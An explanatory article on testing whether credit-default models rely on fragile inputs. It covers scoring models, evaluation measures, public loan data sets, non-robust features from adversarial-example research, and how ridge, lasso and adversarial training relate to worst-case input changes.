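# Testing whether credit-default models rely on fragile inputs: regularisation, noise injection and robust training

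## What does a credit-default model do, and how can its inputs change?

A credit-default model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a loan. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use such models to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. The wider practice is called credit scoring, and its classic case is application scoring. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Seow and colleagues, 2023) describes how a bank uses a predictive model, called a scorecard, to estimate a loan applicant's chance of default before it answers the application.

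A credit-default model is trained on a table in which each row is a past borrower. Each column is an *input*, one fact that the lender held about that borrower, such as income, age or last month's bill. A further column, the *label*, records 1 if the borrower later defaulted and 0 if they repaid. Training a model means choosing its internal numbers so that its predictions fit the labels closely. The trained model then uses a new applicant's inputs to predict their probability of default, which the lender compares with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.18, the lender rejects an applicant at 0.19 but approves one at 0.17.

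The table covers only customers the lender accepted, because a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lent them money. A model's predictions for the kinds of applicant the lender used to refuse therefore rest on few past cases or none. Lessmann and colleagues count this gap in the data among the basic problems of the field.

### The main types of model

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

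p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x's are the inputs and the β's are the coefficients fitted during training. A traditional scorecard is often the same model with the coefficients rescaled into points, so that a loan officer can add them up by hand. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, write that the linear approach has the strongest claim to being the industry standard.

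In an invented example, let z = −1.5 + 0.05D − 0.15I, where D is monthly debt payments as a percentage of monthly income and I is annual income in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant earns $58,000 a year and pays $900 a month on existing debts, so D is 18.6 and I is 5.8. Then z is −1.44 and the predicted probability of default is 0.192. The lender's cut-off is 0.18, so it refuses the application.

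A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is income below $40,000? was last month's payment late?) that ends in a number. Boosting adds together many small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones, usually with XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. Boosted trees pick up thresholds and combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses. Their predictions change in steps, so one more dollar of income can shift a prediction if it crosses a threshold, while $3,000 more can have no effect if it doesn't cross one.

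A neural network passes the inputs through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function after each. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The network's predictions usually change smoothly with the inputs instead of in steps. The newest type, the tabular foundation model, is a large network that its developers have already trained on a great many tables, most of them synthetic. A lender supplies its own labelled rows with the new applicants' data and gets predictions back without further training.

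### Measuring how well a model predicts

The most common performance measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. If a model predicts risks of 0.40 and 0.15 for two defaulters, and 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for three repayers, it orders five of the six defaulter–repayer pairs correctly, all except 0.15 against 0.30. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Gini coefficient, which banks often quote, rescales the AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.67 here.

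AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halve all five probabilities in the example and it stays at 0.83, although every borrower now looks half as risky. Log-loss is sensitive to the probabilities themselves. For each borrower it takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and it averages these with the sign reversed:

log-loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

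where y is the label. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most: a defaulter at 0.40 adds 0.92 to the sum, a defaulter at 0.05 adds 3.00. In the five-borrower example, halving the probabilities raises log-loss from 0.67 to 0.89.

The two measures can disagree on real loans too. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 default data sets, and the averages for four of the methods are as follows.

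| Model | Type | AUC | Gini | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | linear | 0.7147 | 0.4294 | 0.4459 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 0.7496 | 0.4992 | 0.4144 |
| Multilayer perceptron | plain neural network | 0.7399 | 0.4798 | 0.4701 |
| TabPFN-3 | tabular foundation model | 0.7644 | 0.5288 | 0.3886 |

The plain neural network ranks borrowers better than logistic regression but has a worse log-loss. Even TabPFN-3, which leads on both measures, underestimated the average default rate in all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by 0.08. This error matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender with a fixed cut-off will approve people it did not mean to. Likewise, a disturbance to the inputs that lowers everyone's predicted risk by a similar amount will hardly affect AUC but will change many decisions at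 a fixed cut-off.

All of these figures need to come from borrowers outside the training data. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits patterns that happened to hold among the borrowers it was trained on. The usual symptom is a gap between the model's performance on training rows and on held-back rows. On the Taiwan data described below, Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, measured an AUC gap of 0.035 for boosted trees and 0.008 for logistic regression. The boosted trees still had the higher AUC on the held-back clients.

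Test rows held back from the same months as the training data share its economy and application form. An out-of-time test is stricter because it scores the model on loans made after the training period. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), all three models compared had a somewhat lower AUC on later borrowers than on borrowers from the training period, although their ranking stayed the same. The drop can be larger. In one test in *DefaultGNN* (2026), a study of corporate default, models fitted to 2018 data predicted defaults in each year from 2019 to 2023. As the gap widened, XGBoost lost much more accuracy than the study's own model, which uses the network of transactions between firms. An out-of-time test can show that part of a model is out of date, but the score alone does not identify which input is responsible.

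### Two public data sets

Most lenders keep their loan files private, so published tests use a few public tables. The first of the two most relevant here covers 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) lists 23 inputs: credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and the monthly repayment status, bill amount and amount paid from April to September 2005. The label records whether the client defaulted in the following month. OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024) lists 6,636 defaults, or 22.12% of clients. A model that gave every client a 22.12% probability of default would have an AUC of 0.5 and a log-loss of 0.528, a useful baseline for judging results on this table.

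According to the UCI documentation, a repayment status of −1 means that the client paid duly, and 1 to 9 count the months of delay. The values in the file run from −2 to 8, as Hugging Face's *credit card clients* page shows, and the documentation does not explain −2 or 0. Roughly seven in ten clients in the test data of Prakash and colleagues have one of these two codes as their April status. Anyone who wants to alter this input slightly therefore has to guess whether going from −1 to 0 is a small change. Some bills are also negative, down to −165,580 Taiwan dollars for September, presumably because the client had overpaid.

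The second table comes from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with investors online. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, use a widely studied subset of 396,030 loans with 28 columns. Of these loans, 77,673 (19.6%) were "charged off", meaning that the lender had given up expecting repayment, and the rest were paid in full. The inputs include the loan amount (from $500 to $40,000), its term, purpose and interest rate, the borrower's income, the ratio of debt payments to income, home ownership, the number of open accounts, and the balance on revolving credit such as cards. The interest rate and the loan grade reflect Lending Club's own assessment of the borrower's risk, so a model that uses them partly relies on that assessment. Niewzwaag and colleagues drop the issue date because it is a *leaked input*, one that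 a lender would not have when deciding whether to lend.

Other papers use different extracts of the Lending Club data under the same name. The table in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues has 9,578 loans, 13 inputs and a default rate of 16.0%. There is little reason to expect results on one extract to match results on another.

The two tables also suit different tests. Lending Club borrowers report their own income and could misstate it, whereas the Taiwan inputs are mostly the card issuer's own records, which a client can hardly misreport. The Lending Club loans are also dated, which allows an out-of-time test that the Taiwan table cannot support because it is a single snapshot with one label per client.

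### Three ways an input can change

The first is error in measurement or data entry. The Lending Club subset has a median income of $64,000 and a maximum of $8,706,582; the debt-to-income ratio has a median of 16.91 and a maximum of 9,999. Some of the large incomes may be genuine, but a ratio of 9,999 looks like a placeholder or a mistake. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, recommend automatic rules that flag values outside a realistic range. Such a rule would catch the 9,999, but not a clerk's entry of $85,000 for the applicant who earns $58,000. That mistake lowers her debt-to-income ratio to 12.7 and, in the invented model above, her predicted probability of default from 0.192 to 0.105, so the lender approves the loan. Errors of this kind are equally likely in either direction, so one could just as easily have counted against her.

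Deliberate misstatement does have one. Niewzwaag and colleagues list the inputs that a Lending Club applicant could plausibly manipulate: annual income, the debt-to-income ratio, the revolving balance, the share of available credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. Suppose the same applicant writes $64,000. Because Lending Club computes the debt ratio from the income that the borrower reports, one false number improves two inputs at once. The ratio falls to 16.9, the predicted probability to 0.166, and she is under the cut-off. Her means are what they were before. (Her risk may not be quite the same, if people who overstate their income also default more often, but the model has no column for that.)

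The third is drift, a gradual change in the population or the economy that need not be deliberate. Suppose wages, prices, debts and the sum she wants to borrow all rise by 10%. She now earns $63,800 and pays $990 a month. Her debt ratio is still 18.6, and she is no better able to repay. But the model uses income in dollars, so the predicted probability falls to 0.179, just under 0.18.

Prakash and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift: a change in the distribution of the inputs, as with inflation here, a change in the overall default rate, and a change in the link between inputs and default. A recession can cause the third kind by making the applicant's job less secure while her inputs stay the same. The prediction then stays the same when it should change, and altering her inputs won't reveal this failure.

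A model's output should sometimes change when its inputs do. A model that ignored income would be unaffected by changes in it, but would not be much use. Any cut-off will also leave some applicants so close to it that a trivial change in an input reverses the decision. Sudjianto and Zhang reasonably suggest that a small change in income should not dramatically shift a customer's creditworthiness unless something else, such as debt, has also changed significantly. Testing a particular model on a particular table of loans therefore means checking, for each input, which changes would alter the decision when the borrower's risk has not changed.

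## When is a predictive input also a fragile one?

An input can predict default well in past data and still become unreliable when its values change slightly. The standard definition of this fragility comes from research on image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Researchers call the altered photograph an *adversarial example*. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such examples to patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Their definitions work for any table of numbers.

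A *feature*, in their sense, is any function f that turns a row of inputs into one number. It may be a single input or a combination, such as the difference between two bills. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, and they write the label y as +1 or −1. Here +1 will mean default and −1 repayment. The usefulness of a feature is

usefulness = E[y f(x)]

where E is the average over borrowers. It is positive if defaulters tend to have higher values than repayers. Where the link runs the other way, as with income, the feature is the input with its sign reversed. When half the borrowers default, usefulness equals the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label.

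Robust usefulness is the same average after an opponent has changed every row in the most damaging way allowed:

robust usefulness = E[inf y f(x + δ)], with δ in Δ

Here δ is the change to a row, Δ is the set of allowed changes, and inf is the lowest value any allowed change can produce. A feature is *non-robust* if its usefulness is clearly above zero but its robust usefulness is below zero.

Suppose the classes are balanced, the feature is a single rescaled input, f(x) = x, and the opponent may move it by up to ε in either direction. The worst change subtracts ε for a defaulter and adds ε for a repayer. Either way, y·x falls by ε, so robust usefulness is usefulness minus ε. An input with usefulness 0.30 and an allowed change of 0.05 keeps 0.25, but one with usefulness 0.20 and an allowed change of 0.50 falls to −0.30. The second input's average was 0.20 standard deviations above the mean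 for defaulters and 0.20 below for repayers; the change moves these averages to 0.30 below and 0.30 above. If both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the first input's AUC on its own falls from 0.67 to 0.64 and the second's from 0.61 to 0.33, well below chance.

This worst case is pessimistic for lending, because people who will repay have no reason to make themselves look risky. If Δ contains only changes that lower an applicant's apparent risk, the defaulters in the second case still move to −0.30 but the repayers stay at −0.20, so robust usefulness is −0.05.

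These definitions don't refer to a particular model, but the definition of a *fragile input* does. An input is fragile in a given model if changes of a plausible size undo or reverse what it contributes to the prediction. A non-robust feature does no harm in a model that doesn't use it. But as Ilyas and colleagues point out, ordinary training does nothing to stop a model from using it, since any useful feature reduces the training error.

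### The experiments on images

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another by *adversarial training*, which means fitting it to images altered in the direction that most increases its error. They then used the second network to build a "robust" version of the training set. For each photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to both in the same way. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. This removed, as far as they could, any link between the label and patterns that the adversarially trained network ignored. They used the same procedure with the ordinary network to build a "non-robust" version.

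They trained new networks on each version in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test photographs. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
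| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on a different set of images with the same method raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about ten points. The gain is good evidence that part of the weakness lies in the data.

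A second experiment tested whether non-robust features can predict on their own. The researchers altered each photograph slightly until the ordinary network misclassified it, then relabelled it with the network's wrong answer. A photograph that still clearly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". A network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, against 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every class had one fixed wrong label (all dogs became frogs, for example), so the visible patterns consistently indicated the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

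### How general is the result?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features should count as features at all. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust images using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned. As a share of the accuracy from the original CIFAR-10 images, the lowest of the four results was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may be right, but the risk to lenders remains, because credit-default models normally learn from labels and will use a shortcut that works for that kind of training.

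They also found that the protection gained from the "robust" images shrank under stronger attacks, which matters more for loan data. Crawford and colleagues found the same. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a network trained on such images was right 2.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They explain that the new network built new non-robust features from what was left. If credit models behave similarly, deleting a suspect column and refitting may not remove the problem.

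Crawford and colleagues also showed that some attacks do not use predictive patterns. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and tested whether attacks on the original also shifted the copies' outputs, as they should if they exploit a pattern in the data. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies, so these very small changes often exploited a quirk of one training run. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%.

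Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting features share directions in its internal layers. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly so that the effects add up on the one that matters. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more sharing were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. Gorton and Lewis could not control the sharing in a real image network, and they write that the field has no consensus on the mechanism. A scorecard built with logistic regression has no internal layers, so any fragility it has must have another cause.

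Non-robust features also occur in data very different from CIFAR-10. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images and found accuracy above chance on all of them. On tissue slides, accuracy was 59.24%, against 11% for chance. They also compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered slides (88.55% against 76.08%) but less accurate after corruptions such as blur and altered contrast (24.89% against 45.78%). The adversarially trained network did better under corruption on four of the five sets, all but the pneumonia X-rays.

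An input can mislead a model even when nobody has altered it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unmodified photographs from ImageNet. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.28% of them, and only the ordinary one was right on 10.00%. Removing fine detail from the first group corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's errors there, which suggests that the detail had been misleading it. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because the group contained only photographs the ordinary network had got wrong, so its accuracy on them could only rise.

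### Fragile combinations of sturdy inputs

All of these experiments used images and neural networks. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the same thing happens in a plain weighted sum. Let a be the list of weights and s the standard deviation of the weighted sum aᵀx across borrowers, so that the feature is f(x) = aᵀx / s. Then

robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε ‖a‖\* / s

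The first term is the feature's usefulness. The second is the furthest an allowed change can push the feature, measured in the feature's standard deviations. ε is the *perturbation budget*, the permitted size of a change. ‖a‖\*, the dual norm, is the largest shift in the weighted sum that a change of size 1 can cause. If each input may move separately by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The second term is simply subtracted because a change δ adds aᵀδ to every borrower's weighted sum, and the worst value of aᵀδ is the same for every borrower.

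The trouble comes from dividing by s. For example, an invented lender's table contains last month's card bill, with a usefulness of 0.22, and the bill from the month before, with a usefulness of 0.18. Each has a standard deviation of $2,000, and their correlation is 0.98 because most people's balances change slowly. Either bill may be wrong by up to $100, or 0.05 standard deviations, which would lower their usefulness to 0.17 and 0.13 at worst, so each bill is robust on its own.

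The difference between the two bills picks out people whose debt is growing. Because the bills are so alike, the difference has a standard deviation of only $400. Its usefulness is (0.22 − 0.18) / 0.2 = 0.20, about the same as for either bill. But if one bill is $100 too high and the other $100 too low, the difference moves by $200, half its standard deviation, so its robust usefulness is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. A logistic regression that gives one bill a positive coefficient and the other a negative one relies on this difference. Both bills can be fragile inputs in that model, although each would pass on its own.

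The kind of error matters as much as its size. If only one bill can be wrong, the difference between the two bills changes by $100 and its robust usefulness is −0.05. The difference doesn't change if a billing-system fault adds $100 to both bills.

Goh found no single feature that was both useful and non-robust among the main patterns that distinguish trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, so he had to build such features, and he found two ways to do it. One is to add up many weak, largely uncorrelated features. Suppose 25 uncorrelated inputs each have a usefulness of 0.06 and an allowed change of 0.10. Their sum, rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.30 and a robust usefulness of −0.20. A flexible model that pools dozens of minor columns could end up relying on a feature like this.

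The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to change. Let A be the number of missed payments on a credit bureau's file, with usefulness 0.30 and an allowed change of 0.05. Let B be the length of the applicant's comments on the form, which in this example is unrelated to default and can be changed by the applicant by a full standard deviation. If A and B are uncorrelated, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.21 and a robust usefulness of −0.53. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, but all its predictive power comes from A, which is robust, so the sensible repair is to drop B.

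Goh regarded this as a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their framework allows such mixtures, but replied that mixtures could not explain the result of their relabelling experiment. In a mixture only the useless part would flip, so a network trained on the strictly relabelled images would attach the robust pattern to the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. The network classified 43.7% of them correctly. Goh still considered finding a definition that separates the two cases an open problem. A lender that finds a non-robust combination therefore needs to examine its inputs separately to see which ones predict default and which ones change easily.

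### What does not carry over from images

Every pixel is a brightness on the same scale, and a person can look at an altered photograph and confirm that it still shows a dog. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of robustness depends on a human-chosen standard of similarity. People can't check a row of loan data so easily. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) observe in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* that columns are not interchangeable in the way pixels are, and that it takes expertise to tell whether someone has altered a row.

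Their own solution was to count a change as larger if it affected a column that a loan officer would probably check. They used each column's correlation with the outcome as a stand-in for the officer's attention, and attacked neural networks mainly by changing the weakly correlated columns. Across four credit data sets, including the Taiwan and Lending Club data, the attack reversed roughly 95% of decisions in three and 86% in the fourth. They treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped categories that have no natural order, so some of the altered rows may not describe possible applications.

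Differences in units also make changes hard to compare, since a change of 1 could be a dollar of income, a year of age or a month of arrears. Dividing each column by its standard deviation puts the numbers on a common scale, but it doesn't help with categories. A model usually receives a category as a set of 0-or-1 columns, so changing a loan's purpose might mean going from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0]. The straight-line distance is 1.41 whichever two purposes are involved. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a limit loose enough to permit a change of category also permits unrealistically large changes in income.

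Many small changes are also impossible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers and lists the rules that an altered row has to follow. An applicant's date of birth cannot change, an age has to be a plausible whole number, and total debt has to equal the sum of the separate debts. The paper also gives an example of a small change that justifies a refusal. Switching "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single column, but the unemployed applicant really is a worse risk.

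Image researchers more or less assume that a small change to an input doesn't change the right answer. For a loan, whether the right answer changes depends on why the number changed. The applicant in the earlier example who earned $58,000 and wrote $64,000 was no better able to repay. If her employer had given her a $6,000 raise, the entry in the table would have been the same, but the lower predicted risk would have been justified.

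*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes seven properties that an unnoticeable change should have, which suggests the field is far from agreeing on a single measure of "small". Whether an input is robust therefore depends on which changes someone chooses to allow. Suppose stated income has a usefulness of 0.20. It is robust if the only errors are typing slips of up to 0.05 standard deviations, but non-robust if applicants can overstate it by 0.50 standard deviations. A lender that starts checking payslips could make income robust without changing the model.

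### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Non-robustness is only one of the reasons to worry about an input, and people often use the word for the others.

| Property | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | Predicts on unaltered data, but an allowed small change cancels or reverses the link | The difference between two nearly equal card bills |
| Spurious | Tracks default in the training data through a link that will not last | A flag for applications from a phone app that the lender launched in a year when government relief kept defaults low |
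| Leaked | Contains information about the outcome that the lender would not have when deciding | The number of calls the collections department made to the borrower |
| Irrelevant | Has no link with default | The last digit of the application number |
| Merely influential | Moves predictions a lot, for a lasting reason and with little room for error | The interest rate on a Lending Club loan |

Niewzwaag and colleagues found that, of the numerical columns in their Lending Club data, the interest rate had the strongest association with whether the borrower repaid. They infer that an attack on a few influential inputs could do disproportionate damage. That is true of inputs an attacker can change, such as stated income. But Lending Club sets and records the interest rate itself, so the rate is unlikely to be wrong by much. If a test shifts every input by a tenth of a standard deviation and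 shifting the rate changes the predictions most, the result shows only that the rate is important, which the lender probably already knew.

The application number can mislead a tester in a similar way. An overfitted model may have learned a chance pattern in the number's last digit, in which case changing the digit changes the prediction. The digit still doesn't help predict default among new borrowers, so it is noise that the model should not have been given, rather than a useful, non-robust feature.

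Research on images tends to treat non-robust and spurious features as the same thing. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, call photographs "spurious" when the ordinary network classifies them correctly and the adversarially trained one does not. The two kinds of feature may well occur together in images, since the medical networks that relied on non-robust features were usually also the ones most affected by blur and altered contrast. In loan data, a feature can clearly be spurious without being non-robust. The lender's own system records whether an application came through the app, so typing errors can't alter this flag, but it will still fail as a predictor once the relief payments stop.

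A leaked input contains information that would not be available when the model is used to make a prediction. One example is the number of calls a borrower has received from the collections department. This may be both the most predictive and the most robust column in the table, because someone who received nine calls has almost certainly fallen behind, and a miscount of one or two makes no difference. A lender will discover the leak only by asking when its staff recorded the calls.

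## What does a stronger penalty reveal about the inputs a model uses?

Ordinary training keeps any pattern that lowers the error on past borrowers, even if the gain is tiny and depends on large coefficients that nearly cancel out. *Regularisation* discourages this by adding a penalty on large coefficients to the error that training minimises. Lenders normally use it to limit overfitting. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting*, measure overfitting by how much a model's estimate for a training row changes when that row's label changes, and a penalty reduces this change. Lenders can also use regularisation to test the inputs, by strengthening the penalty in steps and checking which coefficients shrink and how much accuracy is lost.

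The two standard penalties are ridge and lasso. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write them as follows for a model that predicts a number y from inputs x with coefficients β:

ridge: (1/n) Σ (y − xᵀβ)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

lasso: (1/n) Σ (y − xᵀβ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The first term is the average squared error over n borrowers, and λ is the *penalty strength*. For a default model, log-loss replaces the squared error. Ridge squares each coefficient, so it shrinks large ones most and rarely sets any to exactly zero. Lasso's penalty grows at the same rate however small the coefficient is, which lets it set some coefficients to exactly zero. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) therefore describes lasso as a method for both shrinkage and variable selection.

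### Running the test

The tester rescales every input to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then refits the model at a series of penalty strengths λ, say from 0.0001 to 10, each about three times the last. At each λ, they record the coefficients, the AUC on held-back borrowers from the training period (the validation AUC) and, if the loans are dated, the AUC on later borrowers. A plot of the coefficients against λ is called a *coefficient path*.

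| As λ rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The coefficient collapses and both AUCs hold | Other inputs contain the same information, or the input was only fitting noise |
| The coefficient collapses, validation AUC falls, out-of-time AUC holds or rises | The link with default belonged to the training period |
| The coefficient collapses and both AUCs fall | The input, alone or in combination, contains lasting information, which may or may not be fragile |
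| The coefficient changes sign | The model was offsetting this input against a near-duplicate |
| The coefficient shrinks slowly | The input predicts default strongly, though it may still be leaked or easy to falsify |

AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers, so it doesn't change if a penalty halves every coefficient. It is better to compare coefficients with one another than with their starting values, and to record log-loss too. A stronger penalty also changes many coefficients at once, so a fall in AUC doesn't identify the input responsible. Deleting one input and refitting the model tests that input more directly.

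### A worked example with two bills

Suppose a model predicts the loss on a card account, in hundreds of dollars, from last month's bill and the bill before it. Both bills are standardised, and their correlation is 0.99. Least squares without a penalty gives them coefficients of +5 and −4, so the model relies heavily on the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

Ridge's effect is easiest to see in the sum of the two coefficients, which is 1, and their difference, which is 9. With correlation ρ, ridge multiplies the sum by (1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ + λ) and the difference by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + λ). At ρ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, these factors are 1.99/2.09 = 0.952 and 0.01/0.11 = 0.091. The sum falls only from 1 to 0.952, while the difference falls from 9 to 0.818. The new coefficients are (0.952 + 0.818)/2 = 0.885 and (0.952 − 0.818)/2 = 0.067. The difference shrinks so much because the two bills rarely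 diverge, so a large coefficient on their divergence improves accuracy too little to offset the penalty it adds.

If each bill contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting change in the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(β₁² + β₂²). This is 0.640 (about $64) without the penalty and 0.089 (about $9) with it. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ. Its last two columns show the increase in average squared error relative to the unpenalised model with exact bills.

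| λ | Last month's bill | Bill before | Typical movement from noise | Added error, exact bills | Added error, noisy bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | −4.00 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.410 |
| 0.001 | 4.59 | −3.59 | 0.583 | 0.003 | 0.343 |
| 0.01 | 2.75 | −1.75 | 0.326 | 0.101 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 | 0.885 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.337 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.288 | 0.047 | 0.508 | 0.511 |

The difference was a useful feature. The unpenalised predictions have a variance of 1.40, and 0.405 of it comes from the difference between the bills, nearly all of which λ = 0.1 gives up. That is worth doing only if the errors in the bills exceed about 0.09 standard deviations. Even when they are 0.1, a λ of 0.01 does better. (It is the square of 0.1, and this is no accident, because random noise in the training data acts as a ridge penalty.)

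The penalty barely reduces the effect of a billing fault that raises both columns by 0.1. The prediction moves by 0.1 without the penalty and by 0.095 with it.

### How penalties relate to worst-case changes

The random errors above sometimes cancel out, but an opponent would choose them so that they don't. Consider logistic regression with labels of +1 for default and −1 for repayment, and write its coefficients as w and its intercept as b, as is usual in this literature. The log-loss for one borrower is

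log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b)))

Let the opponent move every input by at most ε. To do the most damage to a defaulter, the opponent lowers each input with a positive coefficient and raises each with a negative one. For a repayer, the directions reverse. In both cases y(wᵀx + b) falls by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, written ‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

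Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived this penalty in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). (Their printed formula also multiplies it by y, which would turn it into a reward for one class. The version here follows from the definition.) The penalty grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, an average absolute coefficient of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the opponent can add 1 to the weighted sum, which raises a predicted probability of 0.18 to 0.37. In the paper's image example, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% errors was wrong 99% of the time after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel.

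Lasso uses the same sum of absolute coefficients but adds it outside the logarithm, so its effect doesn't depend on the prediction. If ε‖w‖₁ is 0.5, the worst-case change raises the loss by 0.013 for a borrower whom the model classifies correctly with 98% confidence, by 0.28 for one at 50%, and by 0.49 for one it gets wrong with 98% confidence. A lasso penalty of the same size adds 0.5 in all three cases. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the worst-case penalty can begin to disappear once predictions are confident enough. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) adds that a model that still fits poorly spends much of its training in the region where the two penalties act alike.

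The worst-case penalty probably stays closer to a lasso penalty for credit models than for digit classifiers, because defaults are hard to predict. For small ε, its strength is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. A model that assigned every Taiwanese card client the average default rate of 22% would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.34 on average, so the worst-case penalty would be about a third as strong as a lasso penalty with λ = ε. The penalty would weaken as the model improved, but even a good credit model seldom gives either outcome a probability as high as 98%.

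With a different error measure and a different kind of opponent, the match with lasso is exact. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the opponent alter the whole table, with a separate limit cⱼ on the total change to each column. They proved that

max ‖y − (X + ΔX)β‖ = ‖y − Xβ‖ + Σ cⱼ|βⱼ|

Here X is the table, ΔX is the change to it, and the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Altering column j can increase the norm of the prediction errors by at most cⱼ|βⱼ|. The opponent reaches this limit in every column at once by pushing each prediction further in the direction it is already wrong. If the values in column j are typically off by ε per borrower, cⱼ is ε√n. The left side uses the norm of the errors rather than its square, but Xu and colleagues note that this gives the same models as ordinary lasso at different values of λ.

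The theorem explains why some coefficients are zero along a lasso path. Xu and colleagues showed that an input gets a zero coefficient if some allowed change to its column would make it irrelevant. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) therefore calls lasso's zeros a consequence of robustness. For a single standardised input with a limit of ε per borrower, a short calculation shows that the coefficient reaches zero exactly when ε equals the input's correlation with the outcome. When half the borrowers default, robust usefulness, defined earlier as usefulness minus ε, also falls to zero at this point.

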